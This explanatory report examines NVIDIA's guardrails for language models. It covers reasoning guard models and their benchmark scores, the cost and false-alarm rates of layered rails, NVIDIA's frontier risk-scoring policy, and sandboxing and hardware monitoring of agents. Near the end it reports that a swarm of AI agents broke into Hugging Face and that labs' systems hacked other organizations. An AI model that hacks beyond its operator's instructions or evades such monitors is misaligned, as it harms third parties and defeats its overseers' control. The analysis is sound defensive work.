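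A company that edits the list of harms needs a guard that will follow the new version, even where it contradicts the guard's training. A game studio may allow slurs in its dialogue, and a prosecutor's office may need graphic descriptions of crimes. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) tested whether a guard adapts better if it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

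They gave DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, thousands of exchanges with the correct labels and had it explain each label. They then filtered out poor explanations and trained a version of Llama 3.1 to produce explanations like those that remained. The table shows average F1 for guards trained on WildGuard's data.

| Guard | Standard safety tests | Unfamiliar policies |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.832 | 0.845 |
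| Full reasoning | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| One sentence of reasoning | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Trained both ways, reasoning off | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Trained both ways, reasoning on | 0.846 | 0.868 |

The reasoning made little difference on standard tests. It helped more with unfamiliar policies, and adding the topic-following data helped further, raising one guard's score from 0.871 to 0.893. Full reasoning took 171% more time than no reasoning, while reasoning limited to a single sentence took 35% more. The slowest guard still needed about a twentieth of a second per message on NVIDIA's test machine, which had eight high-end chips.

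Even with its reasoning turned off, the guard trained both ways did slightly better on standard tests than the one trained without reasoning. So part of the benefit comes from training on explanations, and a company can get that part without slowing the guard down. Sreedhar and colleagues also found that training on 5,000 explained examples worked as well on the standard tests as training on the full set.

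The explanations are less trustworthy than the verdicts. DeepSeek-R1 had the right answer before it generated its reasons, and Sreedhar and colleagues acknowledged that they had not thoroughly checked whether those reasons were correct. A pharmacy that reads the explanations to learn why the guard blocked a customer may get a plausible but wrong account.

NVIDIA has since extended its guard models to more languages and to images. *CultureGuard* (2025) describes a guard trained on 386,000 samples in nine languages, sorted by the Aegis 2.0 categories. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that handles both images and text, in 12 languages. Parisien did not co-write that paper, but two of his frequent co-authors did, and the guard's training includes the topic-following data. The guard also uses the Aegis 2.0 categories, plus "economic harm",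 which was on the first Aegis list but was dropped from the second.

With reasoning on, this newer guard's F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.83 under a game studio's policy but fell from 0.86 to 0.73 under a film company's. Singh and colleagues recommended leaving reasoning off where speed matters and using it mainly for audits.

### Scores from outside NVIDIA

Two outside groups have tested these guards, both on harmful content rather than on staying on topic. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticized earlier tests for relying on "ad hoc" lists of risks that each organization had drawn up itself. They collected more than 150 published policies, including laws, bar association rules and the conduct codes of companies such as NVIDIA, and extracted over 1,000 rules. They then had LLMs write messages that broke a rule and similar messages that didn't. Two of the authors work at Virtue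 AI, which sells AI security.

The benchmark tested 19 systems, including both 2024 Aegis guards. Across its twelve groups of tests, the original Llama Guard averaged an F1 of 0.26, the permissive Aegis version 0.54 and the defensive version 0.71. The defensive version ranked sixth, and the leader, a small IBM model, averaged 0.76. These results are better evidence for the Aegis data than NVIDIA's own test, because NVIDIA had no part in choosing the messages. But they varied a great deal by subject. The defensive version scored 0.86 on cybersecurity and 0.52 on law, where it caught only 36% of the unsafe messages.

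Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two newer NVIDIA guards in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, which introduces a rival guard. Across nine sets of text prompts, the multilingual guard averaged 0.795 and a small reasoning guard 0.800, above WildGuard's 0.771 but below the 0.843 of the best version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. They did worse at judging chatbots' replies, scoring 0.729 and 0.711, below WildGuard's 0.747. In NVIDIA's own tests, its 2026 guard also trailed Qwen3Guard on English text, by 0.04 for prompts and 0.03 for replies, but beat every rival on images.

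Qwen3Guard has a middle category for controversial messages, much like "Needs Caution". The smaller Qwen model got its 0.843 when Zhu and colleagues counted controversial prompts as safe. When they counted them as unsafe, its score fell to 0.764, below both of NVIDIA's guards. For replies, counting controversial ones as unsafe gave better scores.

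## How far the guardrails can be trusted

Colang rules and trained guards both depend on a model that will sometimes misread a message. The mistake may only annoy a customer, but it could do real damage if the system can also place orders or open files.

### No guarantee that a rule will apply

Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024) reviewed NeMo Guardrails in *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models*, together with Llama Guard and Guardrails AI, a toolkit that checks the structure and quality of an LLM's output. They wrote that Llama Guard "lacks guaranteed reliability" because its verdicts depend on how well the LLM understands the list of harms. For NeMo Guardrails, they pointed to the search for the stored examples closest to a user's message. If a customer's joke about the governor most resembles the pharmacy's examples of small talk, the LLM sees mostly small-talk labels in its prompt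 and will probably choose one, in which case the rule against politics doesn't take effect.

A model can still choose the right next step after mislabeling a message. In the banking test by Rebedea and colleagues, text-davinci-003 labeled 77% of messages correctly but got the next step right for 83%, so it recovered from at least a quarter of its labeling mistakes. About one message in six still led to the wrong step, and more than one in three did when only one example was stored per intent.

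People have already got harmful content past working guardrails, and defenses that stop known attacks tend to fail against stronger ones. To break this cycle, Dong and colleagues looked beyond higher scores and proposed a mathematical guarantee, meaning a proof that no change to an input within a set limit can defeat the system. They noted that the builders of existing guardrails seldom attempt one. Such a proof would be worth having, but the limit might allow for only a few changed words, while a user can write a completely new message.

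Their other main recommendation is easier to follow. They wanted developers to build guardrails the way engineers build safety-critical software for cars and aircraft, by setting precise requirements and testing against them. The pharmacy would have to define exactly what counts as dosage advice before measuring how often the rail catches it.

NVIDIA compensates for unreliable checks by using several of them. Simkin, Parisien and colleagues argued in their risk policy that if an attacker defeats one layer, the others will remain effective. If two checks each miss 10% of harmful messages, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% will get past both.

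The 2023 moderation test gives this some support. With text-davinci-003, the input rail alone blocked 87% of the harmful messages. Adding the output rail raised that to 97%, but it also raised the share of helpful requests blocked from 3% to 5%.

Layers help less when they miss the same things. If one LLM does all the judging, as it could in the 2023 design, a request that it doesn't recognize as harmful might pass every stage. Checks from different developers should make more varied mistakes. Simkin and colleagues listed several that work with the toolkit, including Microsoft's Presidio for personal data and either Llama Guard or Aegis for harmful content. But running both Llama Guard and Aegis would help a company less than it might expect, because the first Aegis guards are retrained versions of Llama Guard.

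### What the checks cost

Rebedea and colleagues estimated that their three-stage design took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as a plain reply. The calls have to run one after another, because the LLM can't choose the next step until it has labeled the message. The moderation rails add a call each, so a fully protected reply could need five calls.

They replied that some developers would gladly pay for more control, that computing would get cheaper, and that smaller models could do part of the work. The labeling test supports the last point, since a 13-billion-parameter Llama model came within one percentage point of text-davinci-003 on banking messages. They were also looking into whether one call could sometimes produce all three stages.

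Checks that don't depend on one another can run at the same time, so the customer waits only for the slowest. NVIDIA reports that five rails running in parallel add about half a second. If a plain reply takes two seconds, the total wait is about two and a half, which is much better than six. Running the rails in parallel saves time but not computation, since all five models still have to run. NVIDIA also measured only independent checks, so the result doesn't show that Colang's three-stage dialogue has become any faster.

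NVIDIA gives two figures on the same page for how much the same five rails increase compliance with a company's policies, a factor of 1.4 and a factor of 1.5. Such ratios are hard to interpret without the underlying rates. An increase by a factor of 1.5 could take compliance from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, a difference that would matter to a bank.

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for a cheaper way to detect jailbreaks. They put the delay from guard models that run on graphics chips (GPUs) at tens to hundreds of milliseconds per request. They compared such models with older kinds of classifier that run on ordinary processors and rely mostly on which words and word fragments appear in a message. The cheapest fine-tuned guard of the kind most companies use cost 45 times as much per request as one of these simple classifiers.

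They then combined the two, using the simple classifier's decision when it was confident and passing the remaining messages to a GPU model. When the test attacks came from the same collections as the training data, the simple classifier handled 80% of messages on its own with almost no loss of accuracy. When the attacks came from other collections, it classified 72% of them as harmless with high confidence, so those never reached the GPU model. A company that saves money this way could lose protection against new kinds of attack.

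Faster hardware avoids that compromise. On December 1, 2026, NVIDIA announced that security companies including CrowdStrike and Cisco had run safety models for agents up to 20 times faster on its Groq 3 LPX system than on existing systems. That figure is a best case, and whether the checks also become cheaper depends on the price of the hardware.

### When most blocks are mistakes

With gpt-3.5-turbo and both moderation rails, the 2023 toolkit blocked about 99% of harmful messages and 2% of helpful ones. Half the messages in the test were harmful, a much larger share than most pharmacies, for example, would get from their customers. At the same rates, helpful messages would make up more of what the toolkit blocked there than they did in the test.

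Suppose the pharmacy receives 10,000 messages and 100 of them are harmful. The rails stop 99 of the harmful messages. They also stop 2% of the other 9,900, which is 198. Two thirds of the blocks are therefore mistakes. If $p$ is the share of messages that are harmful, the share of blocks that are mistaken is

$\frac{0.02(1-p)}{0.99p + 0.02(1-p)}$

and it rises quickly as harmful messages become rarer.

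| Harmful messages in 10,000 | Harmful blocked | Helpful blocked | Share of blocks that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000, as in the test | 4,950 | 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 180 | 15% |
| 100 | 99 | 198 | 67% |
| 10 | 10 | 200 | 95% |

The rails look less useful when compared with no rails at all, since gpt-3.5-turbo alone already refused 93% of the harmful messages. At the pharmacy, the rails would stop six more harmful messages and turn away 198 customers, or 33 for each additional harmful message stopped. With text-davinci-003, which refused far fewer harmful messages by itself, they would turn away about seven customers for each one.

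The test was small, so these numbers are rough. The 2% is two messages out of 100, and a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%. The pharmacy might therefore wrongly block anywhere from 24 to 700 messages. Its customers also have good reasons to ask about overdoses, needles and opioids, and a general-purpose check may be more likely to block these questions than the ordinary requests for help in the test.

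A false alarm usually does much less harm than a missed threat. A customer whose question about needles is wrongly refused can rephrase it or phone the shop. Refusing 33 such questions may be justified if it stops one person from getting instructions for a poison, but not if it only stops one rude joke. The company can also respond more gently to a flagged message, for instance by passing the conversation to an employee.

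Another option is to require two guards to agree before blocking a message. The 2023 toolkit blocks an exchange if either rail flags it, which catches more harm but causes more false alarms. Suppose an unrelated guard with the same error rates reviewed the 297 blocked messages, and the software blocked only those that both guards rejected. It would still stop 98 harmful messages, but only about four helpful ones. Real guards will do worse because they often misclassify the same questions.

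### Scoring severe risks

A rude reply or an invented refund policy is a problem for one business. The *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, which took effect in August 2025, is about harm on a much larger scale. Simkin and colleagues defined a frontier model as a general-purpose model that exceeds the most advanced models in existence, and wrote that NVIDIA was not developing any. They named four hazards that such models might present:

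- cyber offense, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- persuasion and manipulation, including disinformation
- discrimination at scale

The assessment begins by rating the model's intended use, capabilities and autonomy, each from 1 to 5. The highest rating becomes the model risk level.

| Level | Examples of what puts a model there | Oversight |
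|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retail use; machine translation | Engineers document test results |
| 2 | Financial services; text generation | Engineers document test results |
| 3 | Healthcare; molecule discovery | Engineers also document safety measures and review them periodically |
| 4 | Defense; an autonomous agent under human oversight | Detailed assessment and approval by the head of the business unit |
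| 5 | A wide variety of undefined capabilities; an autonomous agent that needs no user approval | Detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee |

The pharmacy's chatbot would be at level 3 or above because it works in healthcare. If it became an agent that ordered refills without asking anyone, its autonomy alone would put it at level 5. Better safety measures don't normally lower the level, but technical limits on how people can use the model may. The example given of an independent committee is NVIDIA's own AI ethics committee, which can be independent of the team that built the model but not of the company that sells it.

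In the detailed assessment, engineers score each hazard:

$\text{risk} = \text{likelihood} \times \text{severity} \times \text{observability}$

Likelihood runs from 1 to 4. Severity is the sum of two numbers, one for how long the harm lasts and one for how suddenly it arrives. Observability is the sum of two others, one for how hard the hazard is to detect and one for how hard it is to predict. Each of these four numbers can be 0.5, 1 or 2, so the product of the three scores runs from 1 to 64. Confusingly, a high observability score means that the hazard is hard to observe.

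Take a model that people could use to spread disinformation. Suppose that misuse is very likely (4), that the harm is intermittent but instantaneous (1 + 2 = 3), and that it is both hidden and random (2 + 2 = 4). The initial risk is

$4 \times 3 \times 4 = 48$

NVIDIA then adds three controls. A guardrail that blocks toxic prompts reduces the likelihood to 2. A limit on how many requests each user can make slows the harm down, which brings severity to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. An invisible watermark makes the output easy to detect, which brings observability to 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. The remaining risk is

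$2 \times 1.5 \times 2.5 = 7.5$

Simkin and colleagues illustrated the method with the same hazard and the same three controls, and their score fell from 49 to 5. But no combination of values in their scoring table gives 49; the nearest possible score is 48. They presented the example as a template, so this may be a slip, but it suggests that nobody checked the example against the table.

A more serious problem is that severity doesn't include the number of people harmed. A wrong dose that kills one patient at once scores the maximum of 4 because the harm is permanent and instantaneous. An epidemic that kills thousands scores only 2.5 if it spreads gradually, although that harm is permanent too. This is a strange way to measure severity in a policy about weapons of mass destruction. Simkin and colleagues cautioned that the exact numbers don't provide much insight and that comparisons between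 models and types of risk are more useful, but leaving out the number of victims would distort those comparisons too.

The policy also lets engineering teams choose their own controls, because Simkin and colleagues considered it infeasible to prescribe them for every model. It provides for pausing development "when necessary" and, as a last resort, withdrawing a model from the market, but sets no score that would trigger either step.

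The policy lists NeMo Guardrails as a way to make a hazard less frequent. This works when the company running the model wants the protection, but someone who downloads an open model to misuse it can leave the rails out. Simkin and colleagues acknowledged that developers have fewer ways to reduce risk once a model is available for download. Embedded rails come with the model, though further training can weaken them. The policy also calls for restrictions on retraining frontier models through NVIDIA's own service. Chatbot rails are therefore most useful against the four hazards on a service that the developer still controls.

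### Controlling what agents can do

Agents create another difficulty because they can do harm without saying anything objectionable. The policy recommends limiting autonomy, for example by restricting web browsing and long tasks, but its four hazards don't include an agent that exceeds its operator's instructions. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that their systems hacked other organizations.

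NVIDIA launched its Open Agent Safety Platform on September 28, 2026. It combines OpenShell, open-source software that restricts what an agent can reach, with Sentry, an optional monitor that runs on separate hardware. Abinaya (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners* that NVIDIA used the term "agent drift" for an agent's movement away from its original instructions, which can result from ambiguous prompts, bugs, missing tools or long tasks, so an agent can drift without an attacker.

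OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts file and network access for the agent and any programs it starts. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* page explains that the software denies access by default, and the operator grants only the permissions a task needs. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks every outgoing request. For example, it can let the pharmacy's agent read a patient's prescription but stop it from changing the record through the same connection. The supervisor also holds the real passwords and inserts them only after approving a request, so nobody can trick the agent into revealing them.

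This avoids much of the labeling problem. Colang's software has to work out whether a sentence is about politics, while OpenShell has to determine whether a request would read or write a particular record. NVIDIA can therefore offer something closer to the proof that Dong and colleagues wanted. Its policy prover uses formal logic to check whether an agent's permissions stay within boundaries the operator has set. If they don't, it can identify a specific action that would break those boundaries. The proof applies to the permissions as the software models them, and the operator still has to choose sensible boundaries.

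Sentry monitors the agent from an NVIDIA BlueField-4 processor, which the agent can't reach. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that NVIDIA said Sentry can quarantine or stop an agent within milliseconds. That would leave an agent little time to do damage, but only if Sentry identifies the right agent. Detecting "suspicious" behavior again involves a trade-off between missed threats and false alarms, at least where the operator hasn't set an exact boundary.

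Justin Boitano, NVIDIA's vice president of enterprise AI, told reporters that the platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach if AI labs had been using it to evaluate their models. This is plausible because OpenShell is designed to block unauthorized connections, but it is a company's account of what its new product would have done. The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* (2026) reported that Boitano would not comment on whether OpenAI or Anthropic planned to monitor training runs with it. However, Mascellino reported that Anthropic was among more than 100 organizations working with the platform.

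The launch also supported NVIDIA's side of a policy debate. ABC News' *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026) contrasted calls by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic for a coordinated slowdown with the view of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that rogue agents are an engineering problem software developers can address. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in that view, and Sentry requires an NVIDIA processor.

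John Myers, Alex Watson, Ali Golshan and Ofir Arkin wrote the technical post in which NVIDIA (2026) introduced the platform. Parisien is not listed in the byline. He could still have contributed, but the byline gives no reason to credit him with the design.

The platform still needs conversational rails. If the pharmacy lets its agent message customers, permissions alone won't stop the agent from telling one of them to take twice the correct dose. Preventing that requires a check on the content of the message, and such checks make errors.
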